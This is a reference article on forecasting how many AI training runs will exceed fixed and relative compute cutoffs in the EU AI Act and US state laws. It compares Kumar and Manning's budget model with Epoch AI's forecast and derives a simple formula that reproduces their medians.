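# Forecasting how many AI training runs will exceed a compute cutoff: budget, record and renewal models

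## Compute cutoffs and what is being counted

A compute cutoff divides AI models into those trained with more than a given amount of computation and those trained with less. The European Union and several US states use such cutoffs to decide which models come under their rules for the most powerful AI systems. A training run is the computation in which a developer fits a model to data. The reach of the rules depends on how many training runs will pass the cutoff, which nobody knows in advance. An agency that guesses too low may lack the capacity to apply its own rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives this risk as a reason for forecasting the number.

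Three kinds of statistical model can forecast how many training runs will exceed a compute cutoff. A budget model divides all the compute that developers will use for training in a year among large and small runs. Record theory treats the sizes of successive runs as random draws and works out how often a draw exceeds every earlier one. Renewal theory starts from the waiting times between events, such as the months between one run above the cutoff and the next. These models can give similar forecasts for one count and different forecasts for another, so a forecaster has to decide first which runs to count, over what period and against which cutoff.

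### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total doesn't depend on how fast the operations are done. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116 days on a cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 operations per second, and under twelve days on a cluster ten times as fast.

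Legislators want to regulate the most capable models, and they use training compute as a proxy for capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a widely used database of AI models, justifies this proxy in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the link between training compute and benchmark scores. A recital to the EU AI Act more cautiously describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

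Compute also has a practical advantage over capability tests. A developer can calculate it before training from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In making that recommendation, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute is hard to verify because many developers do not publish it. Epoch AI had values for only 44 of the 70 base models from 2023 that it classed as notable for their citations, cost, use, performance or historical importance.

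A compute cutoff is a coarse filter, and both laws add other tests. The European Commission can place a model in the regulated class based on other evidence, whatever its training compute. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### The cutoffs in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. Providers of such models have had duties under the Act since August 2025.

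California's cutoff is ten times as high. SB 53 covers foundation models (models trained on broad data for general use) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models.

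Two more states have adopted laws that are not yet in force. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) sets the 10^26 cutoff in almost the same words as California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed a similar act on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties following in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same 10^26 cutoff.

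In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule whose requirements for "controlled models" began at 10^26 FLOP. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Forecasts from early 2025 often cite the Framework as their reason for counting runs above 10^26 FLOP. Those counts are still useful because the state laws use the same figure.

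### Fixed and relative cutoffs

All of these cutoffs stay fixed until somebody amends the statute, but the frontier, meaning the training compute of the largest run so far, keeps growing. Kumar and Manning put the growth of training compute at about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, and Epoch AI uses 4.6-fold for the largest run. At 4.6-fold a year, the frontier grows tenfold, or by one order of magnitude, every 18 months (a calculation made for this reference, which assumes that the rate holds). A cutoff equal to the largest run on the day a law passes would therefore be a tenth of the largest run a year and a half later, and a hundredth after three years.

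This has already happened, in part, to the EU's cutoff. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 FLOP cutoff is meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing at the time. The largest run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning cited estimates of roughly 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, had come out that February.

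Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the EU cutoff when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", and California's yearly recommendations, due from January 2027, have a similar purpose. Any forecast for a fixed cutoff therefore assumes that the cutoff will not change.

A relative cutoff is a set fraction, such as one tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far (the frontier), so it rises whenever the frontier does. Kumar and Manning call these cutoffs "frontier-connected thresholds". Let C be the training compute of a run and M(t) the frontier at time t. The run passes a fixed cutoff c if C > c, and a relative cutoff with fraction f if C > f × M(t). None of the laws above contains a relative cutoff.

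The difference between fixed and relative cutoffs is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 10^24 to 10^25 is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26. If the frontier grows by a constant factor each year, it appears as a straight line. A cutoff set at one tenth of the frontier is a parallel line one order of magnitude lower, while a fixed cutoff is a horizontal line that the frontier rises further above each year. Statisticians usually work with natural logarithms (ln), in which one order of magnitude is about 2.30 units and 4.6-fold annual growth is about 1.53 units a year.

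The date at which an analyst reads off M(t) can change the count under a relative cutoff a good deal. Suppose a developer finishes a run in January at one eighth of the frontier. The run passes a one-tenth cutoff when compared with the largest earlier run. If the frontier then grows 4.6-fold by December, the same run is only about 1/37 of the year's largest and fails. Kumar and Manning compare each year's models with the largest model of that year, which is the stricter test for runs early in the year. In record theory, it is more natural to compare each run with the ones before it.

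### Annual and cumulative counts

The annual count is the number of runs that pass a cutoff in one year, and the cumulative count is the number that have passed it to date. An office that examines each new model on release needs the annual count to plan its work. The cumulative count is more useful for estimating how many models an office might have to supervise at once, though it includes models that developers have since withdrawn.

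The invented numbers below show three ways in which an annual count might develop, each starting from ten runs.

| Year | Flat: annual | Flat: cumulative | Straight line: annual | Straight line: cumulative | Doubling: annual | Doubling: cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 150 |
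| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 160 | 310 |

In the straight-line case, the annual count rises by ten runs every year, and the cumulative count after n years is 5n(n + 1), which curves upward as a parabola. An upward curve in a chart of cumulative counts therefore shows only that the annual count is rising, not that it is accelerating. In the flat case, the cumulative counts are the same numbers as the annual counts in the straight-line case, so a reader who mistakes them for annual counts will think the annual count is growing when it is constant.

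Kumar and Manning call growth above a cutoff superlinear if each year adds more runs than the year before. This condition is weak, because both the straight-line series and the doubling series meet it, even though the first adds 50 runs in the fifth year and the second adds 160. The two series are identical for the first two years, and after three years their totals are still only 60 and 70. For a cutoff that no run passed until 2025, the record is too short to tell such cases apart by eye, so the choice between them has to depend largely on a model of how the runs arise.

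The cumulative number of runs above a fixed cutoff can never fall, because a run that exceeds the cutoff always will. Under a relative cutoff, an analyst can count every run that qualified on its release date, which also gives a total that never falls, or only the runs that still qualify today. The second count can drop suddenly. If the cutoff is one-tenth of the largest run's compute, a new run more than ten times as large as any other would be the only one above it. Forecasts for relative cutoffs therefore usually give annual counts.

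### Random draws and Poisson processes

The simplest statistical model treats the sizes of training runs as independent and identically distributed, meaning that the size of one run gives no information about the size of another and that all the sizes come from the same probability distribution. If a year has n runs and each has probability p of passing a cutoff, the expected annual count is n × p. For example, if 50 runs each have a one-in-ten chance, five will pass on average.

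Training runs plainly break the second condition, because the typical run is larger every year. The usual repair is to split the logarithm of a run's compute into a trend and a random part:

ln C = a + g × t + Z

Here a is a starting level, t is the date of the run in years, and g is the drift, the steady yearly rise in typical size on the logarithmic scale. Only the random part Z has to be independent and identically distributed. With a positive drift, the chance that a run passes a fixed cutoff rises each year, even if the number of runs per year stays the same.

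A second tool, the counting process, describes when the runs happen. It is the number of events N(t) up to time t, a whole number that never decreases. The cumulative count of runs above a fixed cutoff is a counting process, and the annual count is N(t) − N(t − 1).

The most common counting process is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at some rate. If the rate is a constant λ per year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is

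P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The mean and variance of this distribution are both λ. At a rate of 15 runs a year, the standard deviation is just under four, and the count falls from 8 to 23 in about 96 years out of 100. The yearly count can therefore vary a lot even when the underlying rate is constant.

The rate λ(t) may also vary with time. The expected number of events between two dates is then the area under λ(t) between them, and the actual number still has a Poisson distribution with that mean. On average, a rate of 5 + 10t gives the straight-line column of the table, and a rate that doubles each year gives the doubling column.

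The two tools combine in a simple rule. Suppose that runs of every size arrive as a Poisson process at rate r(t), and that each independently has probability p(t) of passing a fixed cutoff. The runs above the cutoff then form a Poisson process of their own, with rate

λ(t) = r(t) × p(t)

If developers finish 50 runs every year and the share above the cutoff rises from 2% to 10%, the expected annual count rises from one to five. More runs at an unchanged share could produce the same increase, so the count alone is not enough to distinguish the two causes. With a relative cutoff, a run's chance of qualifying depends on how large earlier runs were, so the qualifying runs need not form a Poisson process even if the runs as a whole do.

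### The two patterns

Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning both project that the number of models above fixed compute cutoffs will grow superlinearly. The number above a relative cutoff of one tenth of the largest training run's compute is much steadier, with Kumar and Manning forecasting a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The evidence for the calm pattern is weaker than that range suggests. In Epoch AI's data, the number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, a rate that would double it in six to seven years. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and the median year had only three such models. Poisson variation alone would give a count of three a standard deviation of 1.7, so a few years of data could not distinguish 11% growth from none. "Roughly flat" is a fair description if it allows for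 a slow rise.

Both patterns come from the same runs, so a model has to reproduce both. A model that explains the rising count above 10^25 by assuming ever more runs of every size will also predict a rising count near the frontier, unless something offsets this. Holding the count near the frontier constant avoids that problem, but the model must still make the count above a fixed cutoff rise every year at the right rate.

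## Forecasting from a compute budget

Budget models start from the fact that a year's training runs cannot together use more computation than the chips available to developers can deliver. A forecaster estimates how much compute all developers will use for training in a year, divides it among runs of different sizes, and counts the runs above the cutoff. Kumar and Manning made their forecast this way in April 2025. Epoch AI, which published its forecast five weeks later, started from the money invested in the largest run and used total compute only as a check.

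### The case for starting from total compute

The sizes of a year's training runs add up to that year's total training compute, T, so at most T/c runs can exceed a cutoff c. Kumar and Manning put T for 2023 at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers could have finished at most 13 runs above 10^25 FLOP that year, and the data contain four. A model built only on the sizes or waiting times of past runs has no such ceiling, so it can forecast more runs than the available chips could support.

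Total compute is also easier to forecast than any single run. If one developer postpones a project, the year's largest run may shrink several-fold while the world's chip supply stays the same. Analysts can partly predict how fast that supply will grow. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) traced its growth rate to two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, the main supplier of the packaging, had announced its expansion plans through 2026. Analysts can check the total afterwards against chip sales, from which Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

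To forecast the count from total compute, a forecaster must also know how developers divide that compute among runs. The compute of 2023 was enough for 13 runs just above 10^25 FLOP, or for thousands of small runs and none above it. The best evidence for the budget view is that the form of the division hardly changed while the total grew rapidly. In Kumar and Manning's data, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, or more than 60,000-fold over six years, and one simple curve describes the division throughout.

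### Estimating the budget

Kumar and Manning first project the compute used for all AI workloads, both training and inference (running finished models). They combine two estimates of its annual growth, the 6.3-fold historical rate for training compute and Dean's projection of 3.4-fold. They give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective, and arrive at about 4.1-fold a year. In the simulations, the rate varies randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5.

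Dean's 3.4-fold figure is a projection for one company, which isn't quite what Kumar and Manning needed. Dean multiplied 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock of AI chips by 1.5-fold growth in the share of that stock used by the leading AI company. Kumar and Manning interpret the 1.5 as growth in the share of the world's chips that do AI work. With 2.25 in place of 3.4, the same weights would have given about 3.3-fold growth (calculated for this reference).

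Later measurements also point to a lower rate for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

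A rate of 4.1-fold a year therefore looks too fast for the world and about right for the leading companies. After four years, 4.1-fold growth gives a budget 3.5 times as large as threefold growth does. For a cutoff close to the frontier, the leading companies' rate may still be the better input, since they train most of the largest runs. But they can't outgrow the rest of the world for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples, use about 80% of it within five years.

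Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The 40% also comes from Dean, who gives it as a best guess for OpenAI in 2024. Dean expects the leading company's share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, but Kumar and Manning thought that fall too steep for a baseline and stopped at 30%. In their model, the training budget grows 4.1-fold in most years but only about 3.1-fold in 2027, because the share drops that year.

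Company accounts suggest that 40% is too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final training runs with the cost of all research and development compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, and most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These totals exclude inference for customers, so the share of all compute would be lower still. But the percentages measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the share of operations is probably somewhat higher. An error in the level of the share has a limited effect on the forecast if the model starts from the right number of runs, though an unexpected change in the share would have a larger one. The model's starting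 number was roughly right, since its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI's data had 24.

### Dividing the budget among runs

Let M be the size of the year's largest run and m the size of any run as a fraction of M. Kumar and Manning plotted A(m), the share of a year's training compute that goes to runs of relative size m or smaller, with both axes logarithmic. For every year from 2017 to 2023 the points lay close to a straight line. The line has to pass through the point where m and A are both 1, because the largest run and everything below it account for all the compute. This leaves a single unknown, the slope k:

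A(m) = m^k

The slope, k, is the allocation exponent. Runs between sizes x and 10x receive a share of (10^k − 1) × x^k, and runs between 10x and 100x receive 10^k times as much. At k = 1, each order of magnitude gets ten times as much compute as the one below it. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest get 90%, the next order of magnitude down gets 9%, and the one after gets 0.9%. The top order of magnitude gets 87% at k = 0.9 and 92% at k = 1.1. The historical slopes were spread fairly evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, so Kumar and Manning draw k at random from that range.

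Three of the percentages in their worked example for 2023 are a hundred times too small. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, received 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, or 90% of the total, and the next order of magnitude received 1.16 × 10^25, or 8.6%. The errors are in the three groups below those. For instance, the group that received 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP is listed at 0.010%, but its correct share is 1.0%. The FLOP figures are consistent with a slope near 1 and are the ones to use.

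Because m is relative to the year's largest run, the method also needs the size of that run, M. Kumar and Manning calculate it as M = L × T, where the largest-run share L is the fraction of the year's training compute T that the largest run uses. This share was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, 15% in 2022, 37% in 2023 (implied by their totals) and about 10% in 2024. They exclude the 2018 value of 78% as an outlier and let L range from 0.05 to 0.5.

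Within that range they favour low values for 2025 to 2028. Their distribution for those years has a median of about 0.16 (calculated for this reference from its formula), whereas an even spread would have a median of 0.275. They expected more developers to train at the largest scale, which a low L allows. If the largest run uses half of all training compute, there can be at most two runs of that size, but if it uses 5%, there could be up to 20.

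In the last step, the program draws runs of random size for each order of magnitude until they use up the compute assigned to that group. Kumar and Manning give an example with a total of 10^30 FLOP and k = 1, in which the top order of magnitude receives 9 × 10^29 FLOP. With L = 0.05, the largest run is 5 × 10^28 FLOP and an average run in the top group is about 1.6 × 10^28, so roughly 56 of them fit. With L = 0.5, the runs are ten times as large and only about five fit. Each lower group holds the same number of runs as the top one, because the compute and the size of the runs both fall tenfold from one group to the next. Kumar and Manning repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times with fresh random values and report the median and the middle 90% of the results.

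Kumar and Manning rejected the more familiar approach of fitting a standard probability distribution, such as a normal curve, to the logarithms of past run sizes, extending it into the future and drawing runs from it. They could not tell which distribution, if any, fitted the historical sizes well. They also wanted total compute to govern the result, since they regarded it as a strong constraint that was fairly simple to forecast. Their alternative relies on more assumptions than they suggest, because they have in effect chosen a parametric distribution for the compute instead of one for the runs. A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law, and once k and L are known, it determines how the number of runs falls with size.

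### Projections to 2028

The table gives Kumar and Manning's cumulative medians for the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Fixed cutoff | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

They also project a median of 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028 and three above 10^28.

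The medians for 10^25 rise by 22, 32, 40 and 48 models in successive years. The growth is superlinear, but the yearly additions increase almost linearly, by eight to ten models a year, rather than doubling as "accelerating" might suggest. Kumar and Manning make a similar observation about the cumulative count, whose yearly growth factor falls from 1.96 to 1.41 over the period.

For relative cutoffs, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest. Within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) it is six to eight, and within one and a half orders it is 20 to 24. The medians are steady from year to year, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for one order of magnitude is 7 to 25 models in 2025 and 7 to 35 in 2028.

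The equivalent figure for 2024 is 31, twice as high as for any later year. For that year, Kumar and Manning fixed the size of the largest run instead of drawing it at random. They used the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI's database gives for GPT-4o, which is less than Gemini Ultra used the year before. A smaller largest run lowers the cutoff, so more models exceed it. The fall from 31 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 therefore results mostly from how they set up the first year.

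### Which inputs move the count

Kumar and Manning reran the model with other inputs. The growth rates in the table are weighted averages calculated for this reference from the weights they used. (The caption for the lowest rate lists its two weights in reverse order.)

| Input changed | Median above 10^25 by end of 2028 | Median above 10^26 by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 165 | 81 |
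| Compute grows 3.7-fold a year | 150 | 64 |
| Compute grows 4.4-fold a year | 178 | 87 |
| Compute grows 4.9-fold a year | 195 | 101 |
| L spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.5 | 137 | 68 |
| Training share of 90%, then 70% from 2026 | 221 | 105 |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 | 113 |

The allocation exponent, k, has by far the largest effect on the count above 10^25 FLOP. A lower k moves compute from the largest runs to smaller ones, and by 2028 a 10^25 FLOP run is small, up to three orders of magnitude below the largest. Kumar and Manning tried low values of k as a rough correction for small models that the notable-model data miss. Nobody knows how large the correction should be, so the uncertainty about the 10^25 count is wider than the baseline interval, which covers only k from 0.9 to 1.1.

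They also report a case with k between 0.7 and 0.9, but the result is unreliable. Every number, including the intervals, is identical to the case with the higher training share, so one table must be a copy of the other. The copy is probably the table for k, because its median for 2024 is 46 models above 10^25, and an intermediate k should give a number close to the baseline's 23 and the 19 for k between 0.5 and 0.7. This is unfortunate because a modest reduction in k may be the most realistic correction for missing models.

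The budget itself has a small effect on the count. The higher training share multiplies training compute by 1.75 to 2.3 in every year from 2025, but by 2028 it raises the number of runs above 10^26 by only 30%. Because L is drawn separately from the budget, extra compute makes the largest run proportionally bigger but adds few runs near it in size.

The same change had a very different effect in 2024, where the largest run was fixed. Training compute rose 2.25-fold, and the number of new models above 10^25 rose from 19 to 42, or 2.2-fold (calculated for this reference by subtracting the four models that existed at the end of 2023). A forecaster who knows the budget still has to predict whether developers will use the next increase for larger runs or for more runs.

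### The check against 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it for past years. Each cell below gives the observed count, then the model's median and 90% interval. The counts for fixed cutoffs are cumulative, and the last row counts models within one order of magnitude of the largest in each year.

| Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2; 1 (0–4) | 9; 13 (8–27) | 29; 29 (19–60) | 54; 54 (36–128) |
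| 10^24 FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 3; 2 (0–3) | 8; 8 (3–10) | 19; 22 (13–44) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 4; 4 (0–5) |
| One tenth of the largest | 7; 12 (5–24) | 19; 9 (5–34) | 16; 9 (4–28) | 11; 9 (5–35) |

All the observed counts fall inside the intervals, as do those for half and one and a half orders of magnitude. Kumar and Manning consider this considerable evidence that the intervals for future years will also contain the actual counts.

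The check is weaker evidence than it appears. The ranges for k and L come from data for 2017 to 2023, which include the test years, so the check shows that the forecasting model can reproduce the data it was built from. Four of the twelve cells for fixed cutoffs have an observed count of zero and an interval from zero to zero, and these were too easy to test the model. The agreement for 2022 and 2023 at the fixed cutoffs is still good. The medians match the observed count exactly in four of the five cells where any AI model exceeded the cutoff.

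The forecasts were less accurate for the relative cutoff. The observed count was about twice the median forecast in 2021 and nearly twice in 2022, and it fell within the forecast intervals only because they are so wide. For 2023, any count from 5 to 35 would have been scored as a success.

### Epoch AI's forecast from the largest run

Epoch AI uses six inputs. Three of them determine the size of the largest run: the investment in its computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and its duration. The other three are the number of notable models per year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of run sizes.

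A rough calculation made for this reference combines the first three. At the start of 2025 a leading cluster cost about $3 billion, enough for some 83,000 Nvidia H100s at $36,000 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's range. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days, the run uses about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In the median scenario, investment then grows about threefold a year, computing power per dollar 1.3-fold and duration 1.13-fold. Together, these roughly continue the historical trend of 4.6-fold growth a year.

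To estimate the compute of the other runs, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the logarithm of training compute for notable models from 2010 to 2024. It made a histogram of the models' distances from that line, then shifted and scaled it so that the largest run equals 1. It then reshaped the upper end to contain the chosen number of models near the frontier, without changing the total number. For each future year, the program draws the forecast number of runs from this histogram and counts those above the cutoff.

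Epoch AI varied three inputs to make three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

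The median scenario assumes that the total number of models grows exponentially, by 18% a year. This choice is debatable, because a straight line that adds three or four models a year fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better. Epoch AI used the straight line for the conservative scenario but preferred the exponential for the median one, because the longer record from 2000 supports it and AI publications have also grown exponentially. By 2030 the two trends differ by a factor of more than two.

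Epoch AI used total compute only at the end, when it added up the compute of all the projected runs and worked out how much power the chips would need. In the median scenario, the total is about five times the compute of the largest run. The first version's power demand for 2030 was too high, so Epoch AI lowered the cost of that year's largest cluster from about $300 billion in the median scenario and about $2 trillion in the aggressive one to the figures in the table. The final median scenario needs around 50 gigawatts for training, about half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by 2030. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

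### Sensitivity and backtests

Epoch AI also moved each input from its lowest to its highest value, holding the others constant, to see how the number of models above 10^26 FLOP changed. The number of models near the frontier matters a great deal at first, because 10^26 is near the frontier, but hardly matters by 2030, when the frontier is far beyond the cutoff. The distribution of run sizes and the total number of models have a large effect throughout. Replacing the distribution for 2010 with the one for 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect, and chip efficiency and the length of runs have very little.

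Epoch AI backtested the forecasting model by fitting it to data up to an earlier year and predicting how many new AI models would pass each of four high cutoffs in 2024. The predictions were off by five AI models on average with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019, before GPT-3. Unlike Kumar and Manning's check, this tests the forecasting model on a year outside the data used to fit it. About 20 new AI models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so an error of five would be a quarter of the count at that cutoff.

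The backtests do not test the financial part of the model, because Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute instead of deriving compute from investment. Both backtests also predict the same year, 2024, for which the data were still incomplete.

### How much the budget decides

The two forecasts are close at first. If Epoch AI's dates refer to the start of each year, its median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 30 at the end of 2026, compared with Kumar and Manning's medians of 7 and 24. For the end of 2027, Epoch AI's figure is 80 and Kumar and Manning's is 47. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, while growth in Kumar and Manning's training budget slows in 2027.

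The two forecasts give similar early totals above 10^26 but differ widely near the frontier. Epoch AI's median trend implies six or seven models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2025 (calculated for this reference by working back from 11 in 2030 at 11% growth a year), compared with Kumar and Manning's 14. Epoch AI extended a trend that began in 2010, when few models came close to the largest, while Kumar and Manning used data from 2017 onwards. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence for either account of how developers divide their compute.

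In both forecasts, the count depends more on that division than on the size of the budget, and companies can change the division quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, even though its spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from additional training after the main run, but market pressure left it little time to scale up that additional training. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's exact budget and assumed that the largest run would grow with it would have expected GPT-5's run to be larger than GPT-4.5's.

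## Why the budget model gives a rising fixed count and a flat relative count

Kumar and Manning obtained their forecasts by simulation, but a formula simple enough to work by hand gives nearly the same medians. Its only inputs are the size of the year's largest run and two numbers, k and L, that describe how developers divide their compute. The formula separates the effect of growth in compute from the effect of assumptions about the division. The derivation and all the counts calculated from it were done for this reference.

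### From shares of compute to numbers of runs

As before, T is the year's total training compute, M is the compute used by its largest run, and L = M/T. Runs of relative size m or smaller use a share m^k of the total.

The easiest case is k = 1, where that share equals m. Take a narrow band of relative sizes, from m to m + dm. The runs in this band use T × dm FLOP between them, and each one uses m × M FLOP. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the number of runs in the band:

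T × dm / (m × M) = (1/L) × dm/m

Suppose T is 10^27 FLOP and L is 0.158. Runs between 0.50 and 0.51 times the size of the largest then share 10^25 FLOP and use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, so there is an eighth of a run per year in this band, or one run every eight years on average.

Let c be a cutoff. Adding up all the bands from c/M to 1 gives the annual count above it, n(c). The sum (an integral) of dm/m is a natural logarithm, so

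n(c) = (1/L) × ln(M/c)

The logarithm measures how far the cutoff lies below the largest run, and 1/L is the number of runs per natural-log unit. With L = 0.158, there are 6.3 runs per unit, or 14.6 per order of magnitude, at any distance below the largest run.

For other values of k, the band's share of compute is k × m^(k−1) × dm. The same division and the same adding up give

n(c) = (1/L) × k/(1 − k) × [(M/c)^(1−k) − 1]

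which approaches the logarithmic formula as k approaches 1. Both formulas treat the number of runs as a continuous quantity. They give zero runs at a cutoff equal to M, although the largest run is there, so they can be wrong by about one run near the top.

In their worked example with k = 1 and L = 0.05, Kumar and Manning find 56 runs in the top order of magnitude, but the formula gives 46. They divided the group's compute by the geometric mean of its upper and lower size limits, which is 0.32 of the largest run. Runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale average 0.39 of the largest, so fewer fit in the same compute. At L = 0.158, the geometric mean would give 18 runs and the formula gives 14.6, which agrees with the simulation's medians of 14 to 16.

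### The flat count near the frontier

A relative cutoff with fraction f lies at f × M. Putting this in place of c makes M cancel, and at k = 1 the annual count is

n = (1/L) × ln(1/f)

This expression doesn't include the budget or its growth. If total compute quadruples while k and L stay the same, every run becomes four times as large and so does the cutoff, so the same number of runs exceeds it.

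With L at 0.158, the median of its distribution for 2025 to 2028, the formula gives these counts:

| Cutoff | Formula | Published medians, 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude below the largest run | 7.3 | 6–8 |
| One order of magnitude | 14.6 | 14–16 |
| One and a half orders of magnitude | 21.8 | 20–24 |

Kumar and Manning's forecast is flat because they assume that the ranges for k and L stay the same in all four years. Any simulation that draws k and L from unchanging ranges will give a flat median, whatever happens to the chip supply, so their result is not independent evidence that the number of runs near the frontier will be stable. Such evidence would require data showing that k and L have no trend.

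The relative count depends strongly on L, as the historical data show. In 2020, 2022 and 2023, the largest run's share was 46%, 15% and 37%. For those shares, the formula gives 5, 15 and 6 runs within a factor of ten of the largest, and the data contain 7, 16 and 11. The formula's count is far too low for 2023, but it correctly rises and then falls. The 90% forecast interval for 2028, from 7 to 35 runs, corresponds to values of L from 33% down to 7%.

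Epoch AI doesn't derive a stable count either, since the number of models near the frontier is one of its inputs.

### The rising count above a fixed cutoff

When the cutoff c is fixed and M grows by a factor of G each year, ln(M/c) increases by ln G each year, so the annual count rises by a constant (ln G)/L. For 4.1-fold growth, ln G is 1.41 and the annual count rises by 8.9 runs each year.

The next table compares the formula with the annual additions implied by Kumar and Manning's cumulative medians. It starts from their total for 2023 and uses their growth in training compute, which is 4.1-fold a year except in 2027, when it is about 3.1-fold. L is 0.158 and k is 1 throughout.

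| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Above 10^25: formula | Above 10^25: published | Above 10^26: formula | Above 10^26: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
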